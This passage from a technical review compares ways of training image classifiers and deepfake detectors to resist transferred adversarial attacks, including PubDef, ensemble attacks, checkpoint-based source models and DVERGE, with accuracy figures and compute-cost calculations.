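The gain from one source to the full method is 3 to 6 points, far more than the 0.6 points on Inception v3. Going from one source to ten is also a bigger change than going from two to three. Some of the gain may come from varying the perturbation budget and the attack algorithm, which the full method also does. Choosing sources by the formula takes no more attack passes than choosing at random, but Liu and colleagues still generate 20-step attacks throughout training, so they don't get the saving in computation that fixed sources allow.

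The benefit was smaller against attacks from networks outside the pool's family. Under attacks from a vision transformer on Mini-ImageNet, the protected classifier's accuracy was 64% to 66%, compared with 74.9% on clean images. This was better than every other defence in the comparison, but the transformer's attacks were fairly weak, and an undefended classifier still got 27% to 42% of the images right.

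### A guarantee with a condition

Tramèr and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect protection against unfamiliar models. Stated informally, their theorem is that a network which resists attacks from the fixed source models will also resist a future black-box attacker, as long as that attacker is not much stronger than the ones in training.

The formal version applies to a network that trains only on attacks from fixed sources. With probability at least $1-\eta$, every network $h$ in the class $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

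$$\left|\hat R(h,\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}})-R(h,\mathcal{A}^*)\right| \le \operatorname{disc}_{\mathcal{H}}(\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}},\mathcal{A}^*) + 2R_N(\mathcal{H}) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{N}}\right)$$

The left side is the gap between the average loss on $N$ training attacks and the expected loss under the future attacker $\mathcal{A}^*$. The Rademacher complexity, $R_N(\mathcal{H})$, measures how easily networks of this class can fit random noise, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The discrepancy, $\operatorname{disc}$, expresses the condition on the attacker. For each source, it measures the largest difference, for any pair of networks in the class, between how often the two agree under the training attacks and how often they agree under the future attack. It then averages these differences over the sources. The discrepancy is small if networks that do well against the training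 attacks also tend to do well against the future one.

Nobody can calculate the discrepancy for an attack that doesn't exist yet. The complexity term is also likely to be very large for modern networks, which can memorise random labels, so the bound is unlikely to give a useful number. Its value is in making explicit that training protects against future attacks only to the extent that they resemble the training attacks.

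One way to break the condition is to compute attacks on a defended model. Tramèr and colleagues tested a version of this and found that attacks from one of their ensemble-trained networks did little harm to the other. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports a less reassuring result with newer attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On average, attacks from defended source models reduced the accuracy of defended targets more than attacks from undefended sources. For the four attacks that worked best against defended targets, using a defended source greatly improved transfer. The 2017 ImageNet runs used only undefended models as fixed sources, so they left out the kind of source that now seems most dangerous to a defended model.

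### Working out the cost

Each batch in ensemble adversarial training contains attacks for half of its images. Single-step training with the same mixture therefore takes $1+\tfrac12=1.5$ passes per example. If a developer precomputes the attacks from three fixed sources, only a quarter of the batches need a new one:

$$1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14=1.125$$

Each epoch then takes 25% less computation, but training took more epochs. The two Inception v3 runs converged after 280 epochs, while Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained their single-step version for 187.

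| Inception v3 training | Passes per epoch | Epochs | Total passes per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step adversarial training | 1.5 | 187 | 281 |
| Three fixed sources, attacks precomputed | 1.125 | 280 | 315 |
| Three fixed sources, attacks computed during training | 1.5 | 280 | 420 |

Precomputing the attacks once adds three passes per example, for a total of 318. On these figures, ensemble adversarial training would have taken 13% more computation than the method it replaced. It would have had to converge within about 247 epochs to take the same amount.

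Tramèr and colleagues did not precompute the gradients, so the last row is closest to the computation they used. They kept all the source models in memory and cut the batch on each of their 50 machines from 32 images to 16 to make room. They attribute the slower convergence to the harder attacks and the smaller batches. A developer who precomputed the attacks could keep the larger batch and might need fewer than 280 epochs, but Tramèr and colleagues did not test this.

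The Inception ResNet v2 run looks better, at 175 epochs compared with about 160 for a baseline. If that baseline used single-step adversarial training, the totals would be about 206 passes with precomputed attacks from two sources and 240 without them. Either way, fixed sources can't save much on single-step attacks, because generating them takes only a third of the computation in single-step adversarial training.

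Stored attacks also have to match the random crops used in training. *The Power of Many* (2025) avoids this by training a network to generate perturbations. At the start of every epoch, the paper's method replaces the classifier under attack with a newly initialised, frozen one, so the generator can't specialise in one set of weights. The trained generator is then frozen and used for data augmentation in any later training run. It can perturb a new crop in one forward pass, without a gradient or a stored file. This solves the storage problem, but the attacks can still be outdated because they don't respond to the weaknesses of the model that trains on them.

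### PubDef's attacker

Sitawarin and colleagues designed PubDef to defend against an attacker who can neither train a model nor send many queries. They argue that the attacker may have no suitable public dataset to train on, or that training may cost more than the attack could earn. Sending queries is also risky in malware detection or authentication, where one failed attempt may be enough to expose the attacker. The attacker can still run any known attack algorithm on any public model. The defender knows the same public models, so with $s$ models and $a$ algorithms there are only $s\cdot a$ attacks to prepare for.

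This finite list lets them treat the problem as a game in which the attacker picks an attack and the defender picks a model. In a small version, the attacker runs PGD on one of four public models. The defender has four networks, each trained on attacks from one of those models, and chooses which one classifies the image. Each network does well against the attacks it trained on and worse against the others, so both players should randomise their choices. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that an optimal pair of mixed strategies exists, and linear programming can find it. When both players use these strategies, the defender's expected accuracy is 73.0%.

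The defender does much better with one network that trains on all four attacks. Its accuracies against them were 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0%, so even an attacker who chose the best source would leave it above 90%. The defender no longer has to guess which attack is coming. The training problem is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[L(f_\theta(x),y)+\sum_{i=1}^{sa}\pi_i\,L(f_\theta(x_{\text{adv},i}),y)\right]$$

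where $\pi_i$ is the weight given to attack $i$. The minimax theorem doesn't cover this larger game, because the defender can now choose any weights $\theta$, and there is no known efficient way to find an equilibrium. The game motivates PubDef but doesn't prove that its training is optimal.

The defender has to choose the values of $\pi_i$. The simplest option, one random attack per update, gave the best combination of clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 88.6% robust accuracy. Training only on the attack with the highest current loss is closer to a true min-max problem, but it reached only 87.0%. On ImageNet, random choice gave 58.6%, training on every attack at once gave 62.3%, and weighting the attacks by their recent losses gave 63.0%. The last two gained about four points over random choice but took twice as many passes in the training loop.

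### Four source models out of 24

Training on attacks from every public model would take a lot of computation. Sitawarin and colleagues collected 24 models for each dataset. By their formula, generating attacks from all 24 would take $96T$, compared with $16T$ for four, where $T$ is the time for one epoch of white-box adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, using the full set raised robust accuracy by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about one point.

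They therefore group the public models by training procedure and take one from each group. The four procedures are ordinary training, adversarial training with a limit on the change to each pixel, adversarial training with a limit on the total size of the perturbation (the $\ell_2$ norm), and training against natural corruptions such as blur. They start with any model from the ordinary group and the most robust model from each of the other three. After training PubDef on attacks from these models, they test it against attacks from all the public models. If another model in a group produces stronger attacks than the chosen one, they replace the chosen one with it. They made no replacements for CIFAR-10 and one each for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Those last two datasets had too few public $\ell_2$ models, so PubDef used only three source models for each.

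The cost formula leaves out this search. Running ten-step PGD on 10,000 test images against each of 24 models takes 2.4 million passes, or about $4.4T$ on CIFAR-10. The developer can reuse these attacks after a swap, but has to retrain the defended model.

### How well PubDef works

For the main test, Sitawarin and colleagues ran 11 attack algorithms on all 24 public models, which gave 264 attacks, and reported accuracy under the most damaging one. The white-box models in the table are the most robust public ones with the same architecture as PubDef.

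| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst of 264 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| | White-box adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| | PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Undefended | 81.5% | 0.0% |
| | White-box adversarial training | 68.8% | 32.8% |
| | PubDef | 76.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| | White-box adversarial training | 63.0% | 36.2% |
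| | PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef was 18 to 27 points more robust than white-box training in this test and lost far less clean accuracy. It also needed about half the computation over 50 epochs. The comparison favours PubDef in one respect, because the white-box models also have to withstand attackers who know their weights.

PubDef trained on only three or four of the 264 attacks. Its accuracy against the strongest attack in the full set was lower than against the ones it trained on, by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet. PubDef kept 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attack made from four public models at once, which was no stronger than the best attack made from a single model.

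Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferred attacks cover only a small part of the perturbation budget, so training on a few is enough to learn the rest. They compared the directions of different perturbations of the same image using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Within the two adversarially trained groups, the average similarity was 0.23 and 0.24, and about 15 dimensions explained 90% of the variation in the three images they examined. Among ordinary models, the similarity was only 0.04. The explanation fits adversarially trained sources much better than ordinary ones, and the larger drop on ImageNet is another reason not to rely on it.

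They also tried penalising the new model for having gradients similar to those of the fixed public models, instead of training it on attacks. This reached 49.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with PubDef's 88.6%. For resisting transferred attacks, training on them seems to work much better than just trying to make the new model different from their sources.

In PubDef's tests, the attacker and defender use the same dataset. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, examined what happens when the data changes. They trained five detectors of manipulated faces with attacked images as 20% of the training set. Attacks from a different architecture succeeded 68.7% of the time against undefended detectors. Training on PGD examples from the detector's own architecture reduced this to 34.2%, and using several architectures reduced it to 14.4%. The share of attacked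 images stayed the same, so the improvement didn't come from training on more of them. But the test attacks came from the same five undefended detectors that apparently supplied the training attacks, so the results are only weak evidence of how well the training protects against attacks from unfamiliar source models.

Almost none of the protection carried over to a second dataset of faces, where the attacks succeeded 55.8% of the time against undefended detectors and 54.1% after training on several architectures. Some of those errors would have happened even without an attack, because the detectors were less accurate on the second dataset.

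### What PubDef leaves undefended

White-box PGD reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%, and such a failure may have causes other than masking. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) describes a similar failure in logistic regression, a linear model whose input gradient has the same direction everywhere, up to its sign. The model was trained on clean data and ten PGD copies computed on a frozen, ordinarily trained model. Attacks on the finished model reduced its balanced accuracy, the average over the classes, to 55.0%, compared with 73.3% for a model trained on fresh PGD attacks. Curvature in the loss surface can't mask a linear model's weaknesses, so the failure probably occurred because the weights had moved away from those of the frozen model. The results of individual runs for the fixed attacks weren't kept, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

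Attackers who can send many queries are also a problem. The Square attack needs only the target's output scores. Sitawarin and colleagues tested it with 1,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10, with and without an existing defence that adds random noise to each input.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under 1,000 queries | Clean accuracy with noise | Under 1,000 queries with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
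| Undefended | 96.3% | 0.2% | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| White-box adversarial training | 85.3% | 67.3% | 85.0% | 78.9% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 8.8% | 88.9% | 79.8% |

Without noise, PubDef offers little protection, and on CIFAR-100 it did slightly worse than an undefended model (0.3% against 1.8%). With noise, it is slightly more robust than white-box training. But the noise lowers PubDef's accuracy on clean images by about seven points, and its lead over white-box training on those images shrinks from 10.8 points to 3.9. A company that needs protection from query attacks as well as transferred ones therefore gets much less of PubDef's main advantage.

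PubDef also covers only perturbations that change each pixel by no more than a set amount. A well-funded attacker may be able to train a private source model, for example by collecting images and labelling them with the target. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that attacks from such a model could get past the defence. Keeping the target's weights secret would not prevent this, so a company also has to judge whether its attackers could gather enough data to train such a model.

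## Choosing how many source models to attack, and which

PubDef computes each training perturbation on a single source model. A developer can also attack several models at once, which is called an ensemble attack. Ensemble perturbations usually transfer better but take more computation, so the developer has to decide how many models to attack and which ones.

### Why several source models transfer better

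An attack on $m$ source models $f_1,\dots,f_m$ can increase either their average loss or the loss of their averaged logits, the raw class scores that a classifier turns into probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}L(f_i(x),y)\qquad\text{or}\qquad L\!\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}f_i(x),\,y\right)$$

With averaged losses, a model that is still confidently correct has a small gradient, so the models that the attack has already fooled dominate the average. Averaged logits, which Yang and colleagues use, apply one common error signal to all the models. However, the attack then needs every model's output before it can compute any gradient, so a developer who loads the models one at a time to save memory has to run each model's forward pass twice.

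In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a ten-step momentum attack on ResNet-50 alone fooled four vision transformers 22.8% of the time on average. Adding three more convolutional networks as sources raised this to 54.4% but took four times as many passes. The added models helped more than computing extra gradients on ResNet-50 alone with variance tuning, which reached 46.7% and in its usual setting computes 21 gradients per step.

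A simplified calculation helps explain both the gain and its limits. Suppose each model's gradient consists of a part that all models share and a part of its own, and that these individual parts are perpendicular to each other. Averaging keeps the shared part and shrinks the rest. If two models' gradients have cosine similarity $\rho$, the averaged gradient and the gradient of an unseen model have similarity

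$$\frac{\rho\sqrt{m}}{\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}}$$

Yang and colleagues measured a similarity of about 0.006 between ImageNet models. With that value, the formula gives an alignment of 0.006 for one source model, 0.012 for four and 0.025 for 20. Doubling the alignment therefore takes about four times as many models. This roughly fits their experiments, in which transfer kept improving up to 20 models, but by less and less.

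Because time and memory also grow with the number of models, most ensemble attacks use fewer than five.

### Drawing new models at each step

Selective Ensemble Attack, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, starts from the observation that compute depends on the number of models per step, while transfer also depends on the number used over the whole attack. Earlier ensemble attacks used the same models throughout, so the two numbers were equal. The new method has a pool of $s$ pre-trained models and repeats these operations at each step:

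1. Draw $m$ models at random from the pool.
2. Average their logits and compute the gradient of the loss.
3. Add the gradient, scaled to a standard size, to a running total of earlier gradients.
4. Move each pixel along the sign of that total, within the budget.

Over $T$ steps, the expected number of different models is

$$s\left(1-\left(\frac{s-m}{s}\right)^{T}\right)$$

If the attack draws four models per step from a pool of 20, it uses about 18 different models over ten steps, in 40 passes. The running total of gradients probably explains much of the benefit. It gives old and new gradients equal weight, so the parts of a gradient specific to one model can cancel out across steps as well as within them.

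A small experiment separates the two numbers. It measures average success, the average share of attacked images that four defended ImageNet networks misclassify.

| Models over the whole attack | Models per step | Passes per image | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 30.8% |
| 4 | 3 | 30 | 35.1% |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 35.2% |

Access to a fourth model added 4.3 points, and using it at every step added only another 0.1. The experiment covers only one set of four models, so the size of the gain may reflect how useful that particular model was. Yang and colleagues also tried to confirm the explanation by measuring gradient similarity between steps, but it fell only from 0.0023 to 0.0022, a change too small to be much evidence for it.

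The larger experiment is more convincing. With a pool of 20 convolutional networks, the momentum attack fooled eight target models 72.6% of the time when it used four fixed models, 88.4% when it drew four from the pool at each step, and 93.2% when it used all 20 at every step. Drawing four at each step gave about three quarters of the improvement that using all 20 did, with a fifth of the computation.

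The gain was smaller for attacks that already transferred well. PGN, which uses gradients from many points around the image, rose from 92.9% to 95.9%. The average gain across eight attack methods was 8.5 points.

How the models were drawn mattered little. With two models per step, random draws reached 83.5%, or 85.5% if no model appeared twice. A procedure that learned which models to pick reached 83.0%. Enlarging the pool helped most up to 20 models, and gains were slower from 20 to 40.

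Drawing new models requires having all of them available. The weights of 20 models filled about a fifth of a 24 GB graphics card's memory. Loading models only when needed took 3.7 seconds each on average, or an estimated 133 seconds over a ten-step attack with four models per step. That estimate is for changing models once per step for all 1,000 images together. A developer who precomputes attacks could do the same for a whole training set by running one step on every image before loading the next models. The loading time would then be negligible, but the developer would have to store the unfinished perturbations and gradient totals.

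### SVRE and AdaEA

Other researchers keep the source models fixed and try to combine their gradients better. SVRE makes several smaller updates within each step to reduce the variance between the models' gradients. *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdaEA, which gives more weight to models whose gradients also work against the other models.

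At each step, AdaEA takes a trial step along each model's gradient and measures the loss of every model on the result. If $s_{k,i}$ is the loss of model $k$ after a trial step along model $i$'s gradient, model $i$ gets the score

$$\rho_i=\frac{\beta}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq i}\frac{s_{k,i}}{s_{k,k}}$$

where $K$ is the number of models and $\beta$ controls how strongly the scores affect the weights. A softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. AdaEA also sets the gradient to zero at pixels where the models strongly disagree.

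The trial steps need $K^2$ forward computations. With four models, plain averaging takes the equivalent of eight forward computations per step and AdaEA about 32, if it computes the weighted gradient in a separate pass. The measured difference was much larger. Yang and colleagues timed the attacks on 1,000 images, with four models per step:

| Attack | Average success | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
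| Plain averaging, four fixed models | 72.6% | 5.4 min | 18.4 GB |
| SVRE | 79.8% | 36.8 min | 15.5 GB |
| AdaEA | 73.8% | 88.7 min | 19.1 GB |
| Selective Ensemble Attack, pool of 20 | 88.4% | 5.9 min | 14.1 GB |

At these speeds, attacking ImageNet's training set once would take about five days with Selective Ensemble Attack, 33 days with SVRE, and 79 days with AdaEA. The memory saving over plain averaging may not be real, since a closely related attack on four fixed models used only 14.7 GB.

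Chen and colleagues reported a much larger benefit from AdaEA, more than 15 points over SVRE on CIFAR-10. Later comparisons by other researchers don't confirm this. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the mean over 13 targets, including the four source models, was 66.8% for plain averaging, 66.2% for SVRE and 67.1% for AdaEA. They conclude that adaptive methods outperform plain averaging, but these results hardly support that.

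In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model’s Training*, Li, He and colleagues found almost no difference between AdaEA and plain averaging on ImageNet, even though they mixed convolutional networks with transformers, as Chen and colleagues had. AdaEA reached 52.1% on convolutional targets and 38.4% on transformers, against 52.4% and 37.6% for plain averaging. This weakens one possible explanation for the conflicting results, which is that the later tests used only convolutional sources, whose gradients differ less than those of a mixture. A developer with limited compute has little reason to spend it on AdaEA's weighting.

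### Which models belong in the pool

Some of the advantage of a large pool comes from its variety. Yang and colleagues ran the momentum attack on four fixed models from one family, and separately on one model from each of four families. Six of the targets also appear in their larger experiment, so the averages over those six can be compared across the two experiments.

| Source models | Average success on six targets |
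|---|---|
| Four VGG models | 55.2% |
| Four ResNet models | 65.6% |
| Four DenseNet models | 69.9% |
| One model from each of four families | 71.9% |
| The four fixed models of the larger experiment | 66.7% |
| Four drawn at each step from 20 | 85.3% |

Careful selection explains only part of the gain, since choosing a varied set of four added about five points over the original choice, while drawing from the pool of 20 added nearly 19.

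The pass count also doesn't account for model size. Attacks on the four ResNets took 1.8 minutes per 1,000 images, while attacks on four DPN models took 6.4 minutes and reached 67.4%, only two points more. A developer can often save more time by choosing smaller source models than by removing one from the attack.

Variety among the source models matters most when the target's architecture differs from theirs. An attack on three convolutional networks fooled DeiT-B, a transformer, 58.8% of the time. Adding a fourth convolutional network to the pool raised this to 63.7%, while adding the transformer ViT-B raised it to 84.4%. Against DPN-131, a convolutional network, adding ViT-B raised the success rate only slightly, from 94.7% to 95.9%. A pool for defence should therefore include every broad type of architecture that attackers are likely to use. PubDef selects source models by training procedure,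 which is a different kind of variety, so a developer may need to vary both architecture and training procedure.

### When no suitable models exist

Developers can often download source models instead of training them. For a specialised dataset, they may have to train their own, and 20 separate training runs could take more computation than generating the attacks. Researchers have tried to get several useful source models from one training run.

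Li and colleagues save checkpoints, copies of the weights at different points in a single training run. They argue that a network learns patterns useful for the task first and details specific to its training images later. The gap between training and validation accuracy, $g_t$, measures how far this overfitting has gone at checkpoint $t$. They discard checkpoints with validation accuracy below 60% of the final value and give the rest an importance of

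$$p_t=\frac{e^{-g_t}}{\sum_j e^{-g_j}}$$

They then take checkpoints in descending order of importance until these account for 98% of the total. This left about 40 checkpoints from a 100-epoch run. Adding the more overfitted ones made transfer worse.

The main results compare 40 checkpoints with four ordinary models, so the checkpoint attack uses ten times as many passes. A version that randomly draws four checkpoints at each step makes the comparison fairer. All the ImageNet attacks in the table take ten steps.

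| Source models | Passes per image | Success on convolutional targets | Success on transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional networks and two transformers | 40 | 52.4% | 37.6% |
| Four ResNet-18 checkpoints per step | 40 | 82.1% | 26.8% |
| About 40 ResNet-18 checkpoints per step | about 400 | 89.1% | 33.3% |

With the same number of passes, the ResNet-18 checkpoints did far better on convolutional targets but worse on transformers, so checkpoints evidently cannot replace variety in architecture. Adding checkpoints from a small transformer raised success on transformers to 61.8%, but this requires a second training run and even more passes.

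Li and colleagues do not report the training compute, but the number of runs is a good proxy for it. On CIFAR-10, attacks generated on 40 checkpoints from one run succeeded 99.9% of the time, compared with 98.2% for 40 separately trained models. Training on only 5,000 of the 50,000 images still gave 98.4%. A developer who trains an undefended version of the model as a baseline can save such checkpoints during that run with almost no extra compute.

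Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, choose their source models more deliberately. Two networks with the same architecture and data end up with different weights because training is random. An attacker who doesn't know the target's weights can treat them as a random draw and look for a perturbation that works on average over plausible weights. Gubri and colleagues sample such weights with cyclical stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (cSGLD), which divides a training run into cycles. Each cycle starts with a high learning rate, which moves the network to a new region of good solutions. The learning rate then falls, and the procedure adds random noise and saves several versions of the weights. On ImageNet, each cycle took 45 epochs and produced three samples.

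Against targets with the same architecture, one cSGLD run of 225 epochs transferred as well as four to six separately trained networks. For the ordinary iterative attack with a limit on each pixel, the cSGLD run took 2.36 exaflops of training computation (an exaflop here is $10^{18}$ floating-point operations), compared with 5.92 for the separate networks. The paper's abstract reports a larger reduction, from 11.6 to 2.4 exaflops, or almost a factor of five. The detailed ImageNet results support a factor of 2.5 to 3.5, which is safer to plan around.

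The samples also improve the attack without adding passes, because each step uses one sample per architecture and the next step uses another. Selective Ensemble Attack used the same idea five years later. Gubri and colleagues tested the samples with four source architectures and a fifth as the target, training every source for 135 epochs. Attacks on EfficientNet-B0 succeeded 49.7% of the time with one ordinary network per architecture and 79.4% of the time with one cSGLD run per architecture, using the same number of training epochs and attack passes. On the other four ImageNet targets, the gain was 14 to 30 percentage points.

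Training source models separately can still be worth the extra computation. On CIFAR-10, attacks made on four ordinary networks per architecture transferred better than attacks made with cSGLD under the per-pixel limit. The gain was less than a point on two targets, but 11 and 14 points on two VGG networks. The ordinary networks took four times as many training epochs.

### Whether a better attack makes better training data

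Yang and colleagues show that Selective Ensemble Attack fools more models. They do not train a defence, so their experiments do not establish whether a model trained on the attack's perturbations would be more robust.

Training on ensemble attacks could plausibly work better, because a perturbation that transfers better is likely to raise the loss of the model in training further, bringing it closer to the inner maximum of the min-max problem. But an ensemble attack produces one perturbation meant to work on many models, while attacking each model separately produces several different perturbations, including ones that exploit weaknesses only some models share. Training only on the ensemble perturbation could leave those weaknesses in place. The strongest attack on PubDef came from a single public model, which gives some reason to care about this.

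The deepfake-detector benchmark by Serrano and colleagues varies both the attack and the source models during training but keeps the share of attacked images fixed. The attacks are FGSM, four-step PGD, and FPBA, which also changes an image's frequency patterns that many detectors use to identify manipulation. The table shows the success rate of attacks transferred from another architecture, averaged over the three methods.

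| Attacks used in training | Same dataset, own architecture as source | Same dataset, several sources | Second dataset, own architecture as source | Second dataset, several sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | – | 55.8% | – |
| FGSM | 37.1% | 25.1% | 66.0% | 55.7% |
| PGD | 34.2% | 14.4% | 59.9% | 54.1% |
| FPBA | 44.3% | 25.9% | 51.7% | 48.9% |
| All three | 20.1% | 6.2% | 60.8% | 57.0% |

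Within the dataset, using more source models helped with every attack method, and combining three methods with several source models gave the best result. On clean images, the area under the ROC curve (100 for perfect detection, 50 for guessing) fell only slightly, from 95.4 to 94.3.

Little of this protection carried over to the second dataset. Attacks there succeeded 57.0% of the time after the most varied training, slightly more than the 55.8% without adversarial training. Training on FGSM attacks from the detector's own architecture raised the success rate by ten points.

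Tests that left one attack method out of training support the same conclusion. Transferred FPBA attacks fooled detectors trained on PGD and FGSM 39.9% of the time within the dataset, down from 59.9% without a defence. On the second dataset, the rate rose from 51.5% to 66.2%. The rate on that dataset also rose for PGD and FGSM when each was left out of training. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the detectors overfitted to the particular perturbations in their training data.

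The benchmark also suggests that an attack's success rate is an unreliable guide to its value in training, at least among PGD, FGSM and FPBA. PGD transferred best against undefended detectors, with 89.8% success, and was the best single attack for training within the dataset. But FPBA transferred slightly better than FGSM (59.9% against 56.5%), and training on it gave worse protection. On the second dataset, training on FPBA protected best, although PGD was again the strongest attack.

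Each perturbation in the benchmark came from one detector. The results support using a variety of source models across the training set, but the benchmark didn't include perturbations computed on several models at once.

### Spending a fixed number of passes

If a developer has 20 pre-trained source models and enough compute for 40 attack passes per image, using all 40 for a longer attack on one model is probably the worst choice. In Wang and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, a plain ten-step attack transferred worse than a one-step attack. Even with momentum, the ten-step attack succeeded less than half as often against transformers as an attack on four source models.

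Yang and colleagues' results allow a direct comparison for ten-step momentum attacks. The last two columns include one extra pass for the weight update and are calculated for 50 epochs of training on attacked images.

| Models per step | Attack passes per image | Average success | Passes per epoch, attacks computed once | Passes per epoch, new attacks every epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two drawn from 20 | 20 | 83.5% | 1.4 | 21 |
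| Four fixed | 40 | 72.6% | 1.8 | 41 |
| Four drawn from 20 | 40 | 88.4% | 1.8 | 41 |
| All 20 | 200 | 93.2% | 5.0 | 201 |

Among these options, drawing four models at each step is the best use of 40 passes. If the developer needs new attacks every epoch, drawing two may be better, since it cuts total training compute almost in half and lowers attack success by five points. With stored attacks, the same change saves only about a fifth of the compute.

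More steps could still help if each step uses a new model. Gubri and colleagues used one sample per architecture at each step, and chose 50 steps because success levelled off by then. The developer could therefore use the 40 passes for 20 steps with two models each or 40 steps with one. Yang and colleagues kept the number of steps at ten in their main comparison, so the developer would have to test these combinations.

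For training, the developer could instead use the same 40 passes to run four separate ten-step attacks, each on a different model. Each of the four attacked versions of the image would probably be weaker against unfamiliar models than one good ensemble attack. The defence results so far favour this option, because PubDef and the deepfake detectors both trained on perturbations from single models. If attackers are likely to use ensemble attacks, the developer could replace one or two of the four with attacks that draw new models at each step. Before attacking the full training set, the developer could compare these mixtures in short training runs, testing each on attacks from source models kept out of the pool.

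## Training the members of an ensemble against each other's attacks

The sub-models of an ensemble can also serve as source models for one another. Each sub-model trains on attacks computed on the others, so that a perturbation that fools one no longer fools the rest.

### Sub-models with different weaknesses

White-box adversarial training is meant to remove a model's weaknesses, usually at some loss of clean accuracy. Most of the ensemble methods described here leave each sub-model fragile but are designed to make the sub-models fragile in different ways. If a perturbation fools only one of three sub-models, the other two can usually correct the averaged output. The sub-models can then keep using non-robust features, which are easy to attack but help with clean images.

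Training several networks separately and averaging their outputs gives little protection against transferred attacks, because the networks learn similar fragile patterns. In the 2020 paper on DVERGE, Yang and colleagues tested an ensemble of three ResNet-20 networks trained this way on CIFAR-10. It classified 93.9% of clean images correctly, but only 0.1% under transferred attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.02. An ensemble of eight networks did no better.

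### How DVERGE works

DVERGE begins with two training images chosen independently, for example a ship $x$ with label $y$ and a dog $x_s$ with label $y_s$. For sub-model $f_i$, it searches close to the dog for an image that produces nearly the same internal features as the ship:

$$x'_{f_i^l}(x,x_s)=\arg\min_{z}\;\big\|f_i^l(z)-f_i^l(x)\big\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z-x_s\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

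$f_i^l$ is the output of the sub-model's layer $l$ before the activation function. The search takes ten PGD steps with momentum. A person still sees a dog in the result, but $f_i$ tends to classify it as a ship. Yang and colleagues call this feature distillation, because the perturbation contains the fragile patterns that $f_i$ associates with the ship.

The distilled image also shows whether another sub-model $f_j$ has the same weakness. If $f_j$ classifies it as a ship too, its loss for the label "ship" is low. Averaging this loss in both directions gives a measure of diversity:

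$$d(f_i,f_j)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_i(x'_{f_j^l}(x,x_s)),\,y\big)+L\big(f_j(x'_{f_i^l}(x,x_s)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The average runs over pairs of images and over layers. A high value means that attacks seldom transfer between the two sub-models.

Training could try to maximise $d$ directly, but this loss has no upper limit and the weights might diverge. DVERGE instead trains each sub-model to give the distilled images their original label, "dog" in the example:

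$$\min_{f_i}\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{j\ne i}L\big(f_i(x'_{f_j^l}(x,x_s)),\,y_s\big)$$

This loss can't fall below zero. It has no separate term for clean images, because each distilled image is close to a clean one with the same label.

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Train all $N$ sub-models on clean images.
2. At the start of each epoch, choose a layer $l$ at random.
3. For each batch, draw a second batch of source images.
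4. For each sub-model, use PGD to turn the source images into distilled images.
5. Update each sub-model on the distilled images from the other $N-1$ sub-models, with the source images' labels.

The training loss is much like PubDef's, but all the source models also change during training. A sub-model can reduce its loss by relying on robust features or by switching to fragile patterns that the others don't use. The second option lets it keep more clean accuracy than it would under adversarial training.

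### The cost of $N$ sub-models

With $k$ attack steps, distillation takes $Nk$ passes for each image. The updates take another $N(N-1)$, because every sub-model trains on the images from all the others. The total is

$$Nk+N(N-1)=N(k+N-1)$$

This is an upper limit, because a distillation pass only has to reach layer $l$. The table compares it with other ways of training the same ensemble, using ten attack steps.

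| Training method | Passes per image | $N=3$ | $N=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | $N$ | 3 | 8 |
| Adversarial training on the whole ensemble | $N(k+1)$ | 33 | 88 |
| DVERGE | at most $N(k+N-1)$ | 36 | 136 |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | at most $N(2k+N)$ | 69 | 224 |

On one GPU, 200 epochs with three sub-models took 1.0 hour for ordinary training, 10.5 hours for DVERGE and 11.5 hours for adversarial training. The ratio for adversarial training is close to the 11 expected from counting passes. DVERGE's ratio of 10.5 is below the upper limit of 12, but its distillation stops at a random layer and so should need only about half of each pass on average, which would give a ratio of about seven. The difference is probably due to overheads not included in the count. The timing also seems to exclude the first step of the procedure, which would add about an hour.

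*Ensemble-in-One* (Cai, Ning and colleagues, 2023) reports that training larger ensembles of the same network with DVERGE took 13.5 hours for three sub-models, 26.6 for five and 49.3 for eight. Five sub-models therefore took 2.0 times as long as three, and eight took 3.7 times as long, compared with the 1.9 and 3.8 predicted from the upper limits. Training time eventually grows quadratically with the number of sub-models, but at these sizes the growth is still well below quadratic because the $Nk$ distillation passes outnumber the update passes.

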